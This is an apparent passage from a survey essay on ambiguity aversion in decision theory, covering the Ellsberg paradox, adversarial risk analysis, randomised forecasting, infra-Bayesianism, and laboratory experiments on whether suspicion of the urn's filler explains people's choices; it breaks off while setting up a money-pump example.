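Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply by asking where the Bayesian's probabilities come from. They imagine hearing about a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", two words that could refer to enzymes, ancient grammar or algebra. A Bayesian must assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. She can pick any number without contradicting herself, but she has no reason to pick one over another. They think it is more rational for her to admit this than to act as though she knew the right probability.

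In an example involving an opponent, Gilboa and colleagues describe a government that suspects another country of building nuclear weapons, while its experts disagree about that country's technology and intentions. They argue that if the best decision at a probability of 90% differs from the best decision at 20%, the government can't defend going to war based on a number it chose arbitrarily. It could instead keep to a default, here peace, or compare worst cases. They call neither option perfectly rational, as each is a compromise between keeping one's choices consistent and having grounds for one's beliefs.

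Comparing worst cases may not settle the matter either, since the government may face a nuclear-armed enemy if it waits and may fight a needless war if it attacks. But the example does show that game theory doesn't supply the missing number. A game theorist would treat the other country as a player of unknown type, and would then need a probability for each type.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories don't show the Ellsberg choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he believes that someone can reasonably be unsure which prior to use, and that this uncertainty should affect her choices. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with m possible gods, at most one of which exists. Following the right god is worth 9, following the wrong one −11, and following any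 god when none exists −1. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does.

Someone who chooses one faith on these terms is acting as if its god had at least a 5% chance of existing. If there are more than 20 faiths with equal evidence for each, she can't consistently believe this of all of them, so she has no good reason to believe it of one. If she instead picks at random from m faiths and a god exists, her expected payoff is −11 + 20/m, which is worse than the −10 from a secular life when m is above 20. Nehring concludes that she should choose the secular life. A Bayesian who gave every god the same probability would agree, so the example counts against arbitrary priors but not against carefully chosen ones. The same reasoning applies to someone who guards against one particular trick when she has equal reason to expect 20 others.

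Nehring also objects to calling MEU paranoid. An MEU agent uses the worst prior in the set to compare acts, but she doesn't believe it. Her belief is the whole set, so she differs from Perry, who is certain that Nature is hostile.

In *Rejoinder* (2009), their reply to these critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They regard this as a weakness in the foundations of economics and game theory, and think Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler were right to point it out.

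### Forming beliefs about a designer

A Bayesian who faces a designer needs a probability for each action the designer might take. These probabilities depend on what the designer wants, what he knows and what he expects the Bayesian to do. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues set out in 2009, is a method for estimating these probabilities from one player's point of view.

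She treats his action as an uncertain event in her own decision. She then models his decision as she imagines he sees it. Since she doesn't know his utilities or beliefs, she puts probability distributions over them, draws many possible opponents and works out what each would do. If 80% of the simulated opponents hide the prize under the left cup, she gives that action a probability of 80%. She then picks the action that maximises her own expected utility. She doesn't have to assume that they are in equilibrium or that he is perfectly rational.

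The hider's choice is hard for her to predict because it depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. In the cup game, where the prize is worth $1 on the left and $3 on the right, suppose she starts by assuming that he chooses a cup at random. Her best reply is to lift the right cup. A hider who expects that will use the left, so she should lift the left. A hider who expects that will use the right, so she should lift the right again. Her best reply keeps alternating, however many steps she adds.

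Analysts stop the regress at the level where their information runs out, and there they use a spread-out distribution instead of modelling the other side's reasoning. This gives a definite answer, but the answer can reverse if the opponent thinks one step further than the analyst assumed. Suppose the chooser believes that four hiders in five expect her to go for the $3, and so hide the prize on the left. She lifts the left cup and expects 80 cents, 5 cents more than the 75 she could have guaranteed by randomising. A hider who has followed her reasoning puts the prize on the right, and she gets nothing.

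When the two sides meet repeatedly, she can replace some of this guesswork with a record of what he has done. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, do this for threatened Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine her payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In a threatened one, these also depend on the action of an adversary, who moves at the same time as the agent. She sees his action afterwards. Her estimate of the chance that he will take action b in state s is:

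(α_b + number of times he has done b in s) / (sum of all the α's + number of times she has been in s)

The α's are her starting assumptions, and each equals 1 if she has no information. With two possible actions, if he has done b on seven of eight occasions, her estimate of the probability of b is 8/10. She works out the long-run value of each combination of her action and his, weights those values by her estimates and picks her best action. She doesn't model the adversary's rewards or reasoning, so the regress never starts.

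Ružejnikov and Guy tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two players compete to collect coins. Their agent, which plans ahead using a model of how the game works, did considerably better than an earlier agent that tracked the adversary in a similar way but learned by trial and error without such a model. It kept its advantage over the trial-and-error learners even when it also had to learn how the game worked. However, the method assumes that the adversary's behaviour is almost constant or eventually becomes so. Ružejnikov and Guy defend this assumption when the adversary is also learning, on the grounds that each side becomes more predictable to the other as the records grow. They acknowledge that their agent adapts poorly to a sudden change late in the game.

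An adversary who knows the agent's rule need not settle into fixed behaviour. Suppose an agent of this kind plays a repeated cup game, starting with α's of 1. She lifts the left cup when she estimates the chance of left at more than 3/4, and otherwise lifts the right. The hider has seen the same record, so he can calculate her estimate and put the prize under the other cup. At first she lifts the right cup, so he hides the prize on the left. Once her estimate passes 3/4, she switches to the left cup and he hides the prize on the right. Over time he chooses left about three-quarters of the time and right about one-quarter, the same proportions as a hider who couldn't predict her. She never finds the prize, although she expects to earn about 75 cents a round.

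### An opponent who can compute the next guess

The same thing can happen to any forecaster who uses a deterministic rule, however sophisticated. Suppose she predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, and an opponent chooses each digit. If he can compute her next guess, he can make it wrong every time, giving her 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. At least one of the simple rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" would have been right in at least 5,000 of those rounds.

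She can prevent this by randomising. Let there be N rules that she could follow, and let her regret be the number of mistakes she makes beyond those of the rule that turns out to be best. A standard method, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi present in their 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, keeps her expected regret over T rounds to at most:

√(T ln N / 2)

Each rule starts with a weight of 1, and she multiplies its weight by e^(−η) whenever it makes a mistake, where η is a small positive number. In each round she picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. The proof uses the total weight W, which starts at N. Let B be the number of mistakes the best rule makes and M the number she expects to make.

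- W can't end below e^(−ηB), because the best rule alone has that much weight.
- If she has a chance m of being wrong in some round, ln W falls in that round by at least ηm − η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of exponentials.
- Over all the rounds, then, −ηB ≤ ln N − ηM + η²T/8, which rearranges to M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals the bound. With the two simple rules and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59. The better rule makes at most 5,000 mistakes, so she expects to make at most 5,059, compared with 10,000 if the opponent could compute her guesses.

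The opponent may know her method, the weights, every guess she has made so far, and even the exact probability with which she will guess 1 in this round. But he must not be able to see or predict the result of this round's random draw before he fixes the digit. If he sees it each time, she will again make 10,000 mistakes. If she uses a computer's random number generator and he knows the seed, he can compute her draws and predict her guesses as well as if she had never randomised. Likewise, the person who filled Raiffa's urn must not have been able to see or predict the result of the coin toss before filling it.

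A Bayesian would have posterior probabilities proportional to these weights if she were sure that one of the two rules is right about 50.6% of the time and that the rounds are independent. But she would normally follow the more probable rule, even if it were ahead by a single success, and the opponent could predict that. The randomised forecaster follows the leading rule only slightly more often than the other when the lead is small. If the rule is ahead by ten successes, the randomised forecaster follows it 56% of the time, and if it is ahead by 100, 91% of the time.

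A Bayesian can defend herself in the same way if she thinks the opponent may foresee whatever she settles on but can't foresee a coin toss, because tossing a coin then has a higher expected payoff than either guess. The randomised forecaster doesn't need to have thought of this possibility. Her guarantee holds for every sequence, including those produced by opponents she never imagined. But it only compares her with the N rules on her list, so she may still do badly if all of those rules do.

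### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian learners have guarantees too, but these usually require the prior to give some probability to the process that produces the data. Any prior a learner can write down is unlikely to include an opponent who is as complicated as she is and who may be modelling her. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism in forum posts in 2020, largely to deal with this problem.

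Each hypothesis in their theory is a set of environments, where an ordinary Bayesian would have just one. It may specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent puts probabilities on the hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but judges a policy within each hypothesis by its worst case. In a simple form, with hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ that have probabilities ζ₁ to ζₙ, the value of a policy π is:

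V(π) = the sum, over all i, of ζᵢ × [min over e in Hᵢ of the expected utility of π in environment e]

If every hypothesis contains one environment, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is MEU.

The 90-ball urn shows how this differs from modelling the opponent as a Bayesian would. Suppose the chooser may bet once on red, black or yellow. A Bayesian who is sure that a hostile filler left out the black balls will bet on yellow, which she thinks has a 2/3 chance of winning. If he anticipated this and left out the yellow balls instead, she wins nothing. An infra-Bayesian can hypothesise that the filler may put in any mixture of black and yellow. Under that hypothesis, black and yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case and red is worth 1/3, so she bets on red without having to guess which colour he left out.

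She also avoids the reversal in the card game against the early bookie, because after she sees the mark on a card, she still counts what her policy would have earned if she had seen the other mark.

Having several hypotheses answers Soares's complaint that Perry never relaxes. Suppose an agent can bet on each digit of a long sequence. On one hypothesis, every even-numbered digit is a 1 and the odd-numbered digits could be anything. On another, the odd-numbered digits also follow a pattern. The agent always bets on the even-numbered digits. Now and then it also makes a small bet that the odd-numbered digits follow the pattern, which a permanent pessimist would never do. It stops if it keeps losing these small bets and bets more often if it wins.

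Two later papers analyse how quickly such an agent can learn. They measure regret against the security level of the true hypothesis, which is the most an agent could guarantee if it knew the right set from the start. For example, suppose a chooser doesn't know whether the right-hand cup pays $1 or $3. The game is worth 50 cents to her if it pays $1 and 75 cents if it pays $3. If it pays $3, she has low regret if she soon averages nearly 75 cents.

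In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy considers an agent who repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has a fixed set of possible outcome distributions. The agent doesn't know the set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it each time she chooses that option. For families of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to a much wider class of problems, including ones where the agent's actions change her situation, and let the adversary respond to everything that has happened so far. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which families of hypotheses an agent can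 learn with regret that grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1.

These theorems show that an agent can learn from experience and still keep a worst-case guarantee, which neither Perry nor a Bayesian with the wrong list of opponents can do. But the guarantee covers only the security level, so the agent may still earn far less than it would with a good model of a careless opponent. The more general results also don't account for how much computation the agent needs. Someone must also choose the sets, which can be as arbitrary as choosing a prior. If a set includes every possible environment, its security level is so low that any policy meets it.

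### What the two sides disagree about

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a chooser should take a hostile hider into account. They disagree about whether she should rely on a numerical probability that he will outthink her. They cannot settle this by finding behaviour that no Bayesian could imitate, because a maximin policy is also a best reply to the least favourable prior.

Return to the chooser who expects the prize to be on the left with probability 0.8. Let f be the chance that the hider knows her policy, though not the result of any random draw, and responds in the way that is worst for her. If he doesn't know her policy, her estimate of 0.8 is correct. Her expected payoffs in dollars are then:

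- Always lift left: 0.8 × (1 − f)
- Always lift right: 0.6 × (1 − f)
- Lift left with probability 3/4: 0.75, whatever f is

If f is above 1/16 (6.25%), the last policy is the best available, including all other mixtures. A Bayesian who gives such a hider a 7% chance therefore maximises her expected winnings by doing exactly what maximin recommends. She needs no ambiguity aversion, and she goes back to lifting the left cup if she learns that the hider is a child who always copies his last move. This strongly supports Al-Najjar, Weinstein and Soares.

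But if she puts f at 5%, she lifts the left cup. She expects 76 cents, one more than the guarantee, but gets nothing if the hider does know her policy. Few people could say whether the chance that a stranger has outthought them is 5% or 7%, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler would ask what entitles her to act on either figure. She also loses only 5 cents by randomising against a hider who doesn't know her policy, but 75 by lifting the left cup against one who does.

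A chooser who uses maximin in the cup game and a forecaster who randomizes her guesses don't need to estimate f. They rely instead on an assumption about what the opponent can see, which is often easier to check. The chooser may not know how clever the hider is but still know that he left the room before she rolled the die.

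## Do people treat an unknown urn as a game against whoever filled it?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the Ellsberg choices partly with a psychological claim, that people avoid unknown odds in the laboratory because, outside it, they nearly always face someone who could exploit them. A participant might suspect the experimenter, and then she should mind the unknown odds less once she learns that the person who filled the urn wants her to win, or that nobody could have rigged it. She might instead avoid unknown odds out of habit, and could then continue even when she knows she has no opponent.

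Suspicion is the easier of the two to test. Morris suggested in 1997 that experimenters should vary how much they emphasise their own incentives. Researchers have since varied what the person filling the urn wants and knows, and some have replaced that person with a machine.

### A filler with a stated motive

Dominiak and Duersch ran their urn games at the University of Heidelberg between 2010 and 2013 and published them in 2019, after a 2015 working paper. In the hostile and friendly versions, each filler received an opaque bag with ten marbles of the known colour and added 20 more in any mixture of two other colours. A chooser on the opposite side of the room then made Ellsberg's two choices, and each winning bet paid €4. A hostile filler started with €12 and lost whatever the chooser won, while a friendly filler received the same amount as the chooser. In a standard version, the experimenters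 filled one urn and did not say how.

| Who filled the urn | Choosers | Took the known odds in both problems |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly participant | 31 | 22.6% |
| Hostile participant | 33 | 48.5% |
| Experimenters | 40 | 57.5% |

Behaviour in the friendly version differs significantly from behaviour in the hostile (p = 0.039) and standard (p = 0.004) versions, but the hostile and standard versions do not differ significantly (p = 0.486). An MEU agent with a fixed set of priors would have behaved the same in all three, because she knew equally little about the marbles in each. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people see the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter.

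The first result is good evidence that people respond to the motive of whoever filled the urn when they are told what it is. The conclusion about the standard urn is much less secure, because with so few participants, caution in the standard and hostile versions could easily be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 32 percentage points more caution in the standard version to 14 points less.

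Using the friendly filler as the comparison also has a problem. The two players earn more if they favour the same colour, so people may have given up the known odds to try to match him, not because they had stopped worrying about him. The fillers were trying to match too. They used a single colour more often in the friendly version than in the hostile one (p = 0.023), but they split almost evenly over which colour to use, so few pairs gained anything. A filler with no stake in the bets would have been a better test of suspicion, but the experiment didn't include one.

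Even in the hostile version, 45.5% of participants favoured one colour in both problems, which the filler could have exploited. Dominiak and Duersch accept that some of them probably ignored the filler. Across all three versions, only 8.7% took the unknown odds in both problems, compared with 44.2% who took the known odds, even though both policies guarantee the same average winnings. Dominiak and Duersch can explain this difference by the filler's attitude to risk, but a simple preference for known odds would explain it more easily, since it seems unlikely that many participants thought through that attitude for a prize of €4.

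In a similar study from 2003, *The Role of Competition and Knowledge in the Ellsberg Task*, the psychologists Anton Kühberger and Josef Perner asked people to imagine playing with or against the person who filled a two-colour urn. Dominiak and Duersch describe the results as broadly in line with their own analysis, but the bets were hypothetical.

Dominiak and Duersch also suggest that people facing an ambiguous choice may be trying to judge someone's intentions. They cite two brain-scanning studies. One found that the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex respond differently to ambiguity and to risk, and the other found activity in the same regions when people judge whether someone is deceiving them. This evidence is weak because both regions are active in many other situations.

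### How much suspicion would it take?

In the paired urn game, a filler who has to settle on one urn beforehand can't make both of the unknown-odds bets bad. But a participant may doubt that the experimenter will follow the rules. Dominiak and Duersch report that Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, pointed out that people who maximise ordinary expected utility can make the Ellsberg choices if they suspect the experimenter of not using the procedure he described.

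A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the chooser thinks black and yellow are equally likely if the experimenter is honest. She also thinks there is a chance s that he will look at each bet and then swap the black and yellow balls so that she can't win on the unknown colour. He can't change the 30 red balls or the total. Her chances of winning Ellsberg's four bets are then:

- Bet I (red): 1/3
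- Bet II (black): (1 − s)/3
- Bet III (red or yellow): 1/3 + (1 − s)/3
- Bet IV (black or yellow): 2/3

For any s above zero, she prefers I to II and IV to III. No single probability distribution over the colours can produce this pattern, but she doesn't have a single distribution, because she expects the contents to depend on her bet.

Very little suspicion is needed to explain the choices in most experiments. A person who refuses a 50% chance from the unknown urn in favour of a known 49% needs an s of just over 2%. This makes the account hard to rule out, since few participants will be 98% sure that a stranger in a laboratory is telling the truth. However, the account also implies that people should accept the unknown urn once it pays enough to make up for s. An experiment can therefore test the account by making the known odds considerably worse, as well as by making cheating difficult.

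### Urns that nobody could have rigged

It is hard to design an experiment that makes cheating difficult. Some experimenters have used bets on the weather or the stock market, but a participant may suspect that the experimenter looked up the records before choosing the question. Others have used a transparent bingo blower, which can't pick out a particular ball, but whoever filled the blower knows what is in it.

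In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014), participants built the source of the ambiguity themselves. At the end of an economics class, students hammered nails into a wooden board without knowing what it was for. The experimenters then fixed the board to a frame to make an irregular Galton box, in which balls bounce down through rows of pins and land in bins at the bottom. The bag for the bets would contain 30 marbles, nine of them green and the rest blue or yellow. After everyone had bet, a student would drop 21 rubber balls into the machine, and the bins where they landed would determine the numbers of blue and yellow marbles. Neither the students nor the experimenters could know the result in advance.

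Each student made one bet, either on green or on an unknown colour (blue or yellow) assigned by the experimenters, and won €6 if the colour they bet on came up. Someone who considers blue and yellow equally likely expects 10.5 marbles of each, so she should bet on the unknown colour. In the group that watched the experimenters assemble the machine, 55 of 121 students (45.5%) bet on green. For a control group, the experimenters used the machine in private and said only that the numbers of blue and yellow marbles were unknown. In that group, 20 of 53 students (37.7%) bet on green.

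Aversion was slightly more common when cheating was impossible, though the difference isn't statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 24 percentage points more aversion with the machine to 8 points less. Suspicion could therefore have increased the share betting on green, but not by much.

Kadane's account also does not easily explain why some people bet on green in front of the machine. In the model above, they would need an s of more than 1/7, or about 14%, to give up an expected 10.5 marbles for nine. That is a high level of suspicion about a machine they had helped to build. The students also reported in a questionnaire whether they thought anyone could have manipulated the contents, and their answers did not predict their bets.

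Some of the bets on green were probably careless. A third group of 63 students had 11 green marbles, so green offered better odds than the average for an unknown colour, but 24% of them still bet on the unknown colour. Nearly all of these said they had chosen at random or by intuition. If a similar share of the main group bet carelessly on green, about 22% avoided the unknown colour deliberately. That is close to the 21% of the main group (25 of 121) who explained that green was safer. In the control group, 28% (15 of 53) gave that reason.

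In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen objects that the instructions gave the machine's purpose as making the contents unpredictable, which may have encouraged people to avoid them. The comparison is also imperfect because Oechssler and Roomets recruited extra students from a second university for the control group.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, used simpler precautions. Participants chose a personal colour before they knew what the experiment was about. A student assistant had already filled the unknown bag by drawing 100 chips blindly from a bag of about 1,000, so the experimenters didn't know the mixture either. At the end, a randomly selected participant drew a chip in front of the others, and anyone could inspect the bag.

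In the group that faced the usual choice, 61% of 72 people preferred a known 50% chance of €20 to a bet on their colour from the unknown bag (p = 0.076). Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 Ellsberg experiments, most of which took fewer precautions, and found that on average 57% of participants were averse to ambiguity. Preventing the experimenter from cheating doesn't seem to have made people less averse to ambiguity.

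But the caution was weak. Kocher and colleagues also asked participants what known chance of winning would be as good as the unknown bag. The median answer was 48%, and 63% of participants gave answers close enough to 50% to be classed as neutral. In Kadane's model, an answer of 48% corresponds to an s of only 4%. The precautions may have failed to reduce the typical participant's suspicion below that level.

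The results from other groups in the same experiment are harder to explain by suspicion. These groups faced a 50% chance of losing €20 from an initial payment, a 10% chance of winning €20, or a 10% chance of losing it.

| Known bet on offer | People | Chose the unknown bag instead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 72 | 38.9% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 47.9% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 71 | 57.7% |
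| 10% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 63.0% |

Anyone who fears a rigged bag should avoid it in all four cases, but people were cautious only about the 50% chance of winning, the case that Ellsberg described and most experimenters have studied. If the precautions had removed suspicion in the other three cases, they should have removed it in this one too. Kocher and colleagues also note that earlier experiments often found that people preferred unknown odds when the prize was unlikely or a loss was moderately likely.

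A bet in which rigging can't hurt the chooser provides another test. Suppose she wins if two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with replacement, are the same colour. If g is the share of red balls and the others are black, her chance of winning is:

g² + (1 − g)²

The chance of winning this bet is never below 1/2, even if a hostile filler does his worst and puts in equal numbers of each colour. A bettor should therefore prefer it to any known chance below 50%, however much she distrusts him. Yet in an experiment on two-ball bets with a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, Jabarian found that 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always gave a better chance of winning (*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*).

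Guarding against the worst mix a filler could choose can't justify that choice, which would make sense only if someone could swap the balls between the two draws. Jabarian concludes that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake, not because it might lead to worse odds, and that misunderstanding the bets isn't the main reason. Still, a two-ball bet is harder to evaluate than Ellsberg's original bets, so some people may have disliked its complexity.

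### Keeping the preferred prize secret

A hostile experimenter can work against a participant only if he knows what she wants. When the prize is money, he knows she wants more of it. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008), in *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, instead used two DVDs as prizes, *About a Boy* and *Catch Me If You Can*. Most students in a preliminary survey strongly preferred one film to the other, but an observer could not easily guess which film a given student preferred.

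The main experiment had 140 Dutch students. Each student chose which of two DVDs to mark with a cross and which with a circle. They then drew a card from one of two stacks and rolled a die to determine which symbol won, and so which DVD they received. Each card in the known stack had three crosses and three circles, while a card in the unknown stack could have anything from zero to six crosses. Half of the students first told the experimenter which film they wanted, and the other half kept it to themselves. For some students, drawing from the unknown stack was also 50 cents cheaper.

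| | Preference known to the experimenter | Preference secret |
|---|---|---|
| Same price | 65% chose the known odds | 33% |
| Unknown odds 50 cents cheaper | 43% | 17% |

Both differences between known and secret preferences are significant (p = 0.0016 and p = 0.012). At first this seems to strongly support the suspicion account, because nobody can stack the cards against a preference they don't know.

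Trautmann and colleagues disagree that people treat an unknown urn as a game against whoever filled it. In their study, the experimenter had nothing to gain from cheating, even when he knew which DVD a student preferred, because he gave away a DVD worth €7 whatever happened and the students had decided for themselves what each symbol meant. Yet 65% of the students who stated their preference chose the known odds, a share similar to that in ordinary experiments.

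Their own explanation is fear of being judged. Someone who picks the unknown odds and loses may look foolish, whereas someone who loses a 50–50 gamble has only been unlucky. Other people can't tell that she lost if they don't know which film she wanted. In the groups with secret preferences, 26 of the 40 students who took the unknown odds and had a preference said afterwards that they had won the film they wanted. This is more than expected by chance (p = 0.04), so some may have been covering up a loss. Students who took the known odds showed no such excess.

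Two smaller experiments support the same explanation. In one, 41 students chose between hypothetical bets of €15 with known odds and €16 with unknown odds. Fifteen of the 19 who first had to write down their names and email addresses, in case a researcher wanted to question them, chose the known odds, compared with 11 of the 22 who stayed anonymous (p = 0.029). In the other, 63 people filled in a questionnaire measuring their fear of criticism, then bet for a real €15 in front of a small group. On average, the more fearful half said they would pay €2.91 more for the known bet than for the unknown one, compared with €1.28 more for the other half. However, the two halves did not differ significantly in which bet they chose.

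The DVD result is striking, but it comes from groups of 30 or 40 people. Fear of being judged also can't explain why people with secret preferences chose the known odds significantly less than half the time. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that these people were curious about the unknown cards. Chen objects that the instruction to keep the preference secret may have made the experimenter seem more like an adversary. But it would be strange for people to take more chances with an adversary's cards, unless they felt that keeping the secret had already protected them.

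If people choose the known odds because they fear being judged, they are still responding to someone else, but that onlooker doesn't profit from their losses and can't change the odds. They would choose the known odds to protect their reputation, even when the unknown bet is better on average.

Participants may also be trying to do what they think the researcher expects. Chen suspects that when two bets differ only in whether the odds are known, people infer that they are supposed to pick the known one. This could increase aversion in nearly all of these experiments, but it doesn't explain why the DVD groups differed, because both groups chose between the same two stacks. It may be a bigger problem for Dominiak and Duersch's friendly version, because Chen thinks such pressure could be stronger when the payoffs are aligned.

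### When other participants create the ambiguity

Chen's own experiment, which he also described in a working paper with Martin Schonger, removed the experimenter's advantage in knowledge. Each participant picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley face, to send to everyone else, then chose whether to bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. At that point, nobody in the room knew which symbol that was, and nobody gained by making a participant lose.

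The first version had 418 participants in 16 sessions in Zurich. In 14 of the sessions, more people bet on the symbols than on the coin. These bets were unpaid, so Chen ran further sessions in which a winning bet paid €4 and the computer drew a ball from a virtual urn filled with the other participants' symbols. In the session he describes in most detail, 19 of 30 people bet on the urn and 11 on the coin.

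This apparent reversal of ambiguity aversion may have occurred because participants thought the unknown odds were better. In the first version, people were 48 percentage points more likely to bet on a symbol if they had sent it themselves, which suggests that they expected others to share their taste. In the paid session described above, 60% of the participants had sent the same symbol, so anyone who guessed that symbol had a better chance of winning than with the coin. Chen accepts that a belief in better odds could have outweighed mild ambiguity aversion.

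Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, used a measure that separates people's beliefs from their attitude to ambiguity. Their experiment had three possible events, A, B and C, and 248 students in Rotterdam. For each event, and for each pair of events, they found the known chance of winning €15 that a student considered just as good as a bet on it. Let m₁ be the average of these chances for the three single events and m₂ the average for the three pairs. Their index of ambiguity aversion is:

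b = 1 − (m₁ + m₂)

If a student treats her beliefs as ordinary probabilities, the chances for the single events add up to 1, so m₁ is 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so m₂ is 2/3. That makes b zero, whichever event she thinks most likely. If she dislikes ambiguity, she accepts lower known chances and b is positive.

| What the student bet on | Students | Average b |
|---|---|---|
| The letter on a card from a hidden deck | 88 | 0.07 |
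| Which of three snacks a partner would choose | 80 | 0.01 |
| How a partner would divide money in a trust game | 80 | −0.05 |

Only the cards' figure is significantly above zero, and even for the cards the median student was neutral. In the trust game, a student could take a safe payment or let her partner decide how to divide a larger sum, which gave the partner a chance to betray her.

The students were most cautious about the cards and least cautious about the partner, the opposite of what we would expect if they were worried mainly about other people's motives. Li and colleagues argue that suspicion played no role with the cards, because the students bet both on and against every letter, and each had drawn a sealed envelope containing the question that would count before making any choices. They suggest that people dislike ambiguity when they feel ignorant about its source. The students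 knew nothing about the deck, but they had some idea how other students choose snacks.

This is better evidence that suspicion does not cause the aversion to the cards than it is evidence of how people treat an opponent. The partner in the trust game could hurt the student by being selfish, but she could also win a bet that he would be selfish. Unlike a hostile person filling an urn, he had no reason to make her bets fail. *What you don't know won't hurt you* did find substantial betrayal aversion, so people sometimes mind when someone else controls the result.

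### Trouble with compound lotteries

An unknown urn resembles a compound lottery. Suppose someone draws a number from 0 to 10 at random, puts that many red balls into an urn and adds black balls to make ten. The chance of drawing red is 1/2, but people have to average over 11 possible urns to see this. In Halevy's 2007 experiment, nearly everyone who misjudged such lotteries was averse to ambiguity, and hardly anyone who valued them correctly was. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite this result to support their view that ambiguity aversion comes from a misapplied rule of thumb.

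Chen adds that people's willingness to pay fell about as much for the unknown urn as for a compound lottery with the same chances. The overall share of ambiguity-averse participants is less certain. Oechssler and Roomets put it at 61% in their survey, well below Al-Najjar and Weinstein's figure, so the estimate depends on how one classifies people.

People who mark down ambiguous urns also tend to mark down compound lotteries, which is hard to explain as suspicion of an opponent, because a compound lottery has known odds and nobody chooses the contents of the urn. Suspicion could explain both only if people also doubted that the experimenter would fairly draw the number that determines the contents, so confusion is a simpler explanation.

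Complexity probably isn't the whole explanation either. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, offered people lotteries ranging from a simple one with known odds, through more complicated ones with known odds, to one much like Ellsberg's unknown urn. They found that complexity aversion plays an important role, separate from ambiguity aversion.

People who respond to ambiguity are not always the worse reasoners. In a study that its authors summarised on the website RealKM (2019), those who treated a problem as ambiguous tended to be more reflective, educated and analytic than those who most resembled Bayesians. The authors had expected the reverse. The finding makes it harder to dismiss ambiguity aversion as a simple mistake. It is consistent with Halevy's result, because a person can reason well in general and still dislike compound lotteries.

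### How much of the aversion is suspicion?

Estimates of the effect of suspicion depend heavily on the comparison. In Dominiak and Duersch's experiment, the share of people who took the known odds was 35 percentage points lower with a friendly filler than in the standard version, but part of that drop must come from people trying to match his colour. Oechssler and Roomets kept the bets the same and removed only the possibility of cheating. Their results suggest that suspicion added at most about 8 points, and perhaps nothing, to a total of around 40%. In Baillon, Halevy and Li's experiment with sealed envelopes, people with a single bet were about equally cautious whether the experimenter filled the bag before or after they chose, which also suggests that suspicion has little effect.

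Suspicion of the experimenter is therefore probably a minor cause of the Ellsberg choices in ordinary experiments. People consider the motive of whoever filled the urn when they know what it is, but most don't seem to imagine that someone hostile filled it when nobody mentions who did.

These experiments fit better with the idea that caution is a habit from real contests, because a habit could persist even when people face a machine. But this doesn't explain why the habit appears with a 50% chance of winning and not with a 10% chance, when a cheat could do harm in both cases. Chen proposes testing whether people unlearn the habit and become more willing to choose the ambiguous urn over time. If they still pay to avoid it after many rounds without being cheated, it would be more reasonable to call their caution a taste.

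## Can an opponent exploit ambiguity aversion itself?

A designer who knows that people avoid unknown odds, whether by taste or by habit, can predict what they will refuse, what they will overpay for and what will change their minds. The designer may then be able to profit from the caution that was supposed to protect them.

### Two tickets on one urn

An urn holds red and black balls, and an MEU agent thinks the chance of drawing red is between 0.3 and 0.7. She cares only about expected money. She owns a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and another that pays $100 if it is black, so together they pay $100 for certain.

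If she values each ticket separately, at its worst-case $30, a trader can buy both for $30.01 each. He pays $60.02, collects $100 and makes $39.98 without taking any risk or knowing anything about the urn.

The trick fails if she values her tickets together. The pair guarantees her $100, and the black ticket alone is worth $30 to her, so she asks at least $70 for the red one. She will then sell the black ticket for $30, so the trader pays at least $100 in total. She only has to compare what she owns before each trade with what she would own after it, which takes no foresight.

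She does need foresight to avoid missing a profit. Suppose she starts with no tickets, and a seller must offer her both at $40 each. If he offers the red ticket, withdraws it when she refuses and then offers the black one, she turns down both, because each is worth only $30 to her on its own. Buying both would have earned her $20 whatever the colour of the ball. She would have bought the red ticket if she had known the black one was coming and planned to buy it too.

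### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending with what she had at the start but less money. Valuing her whole holding doesn't protect her from a pump if she learns something between trades and recalculates the worst case.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe several problems of this kind, using an urn with Ellsberg's proportions and prizes of $10. Their examples are easy to turn into a pump. Suppose the agent owns bet III on the 90-ball urn, which wins on red or yellow. A trader then makes two offers:

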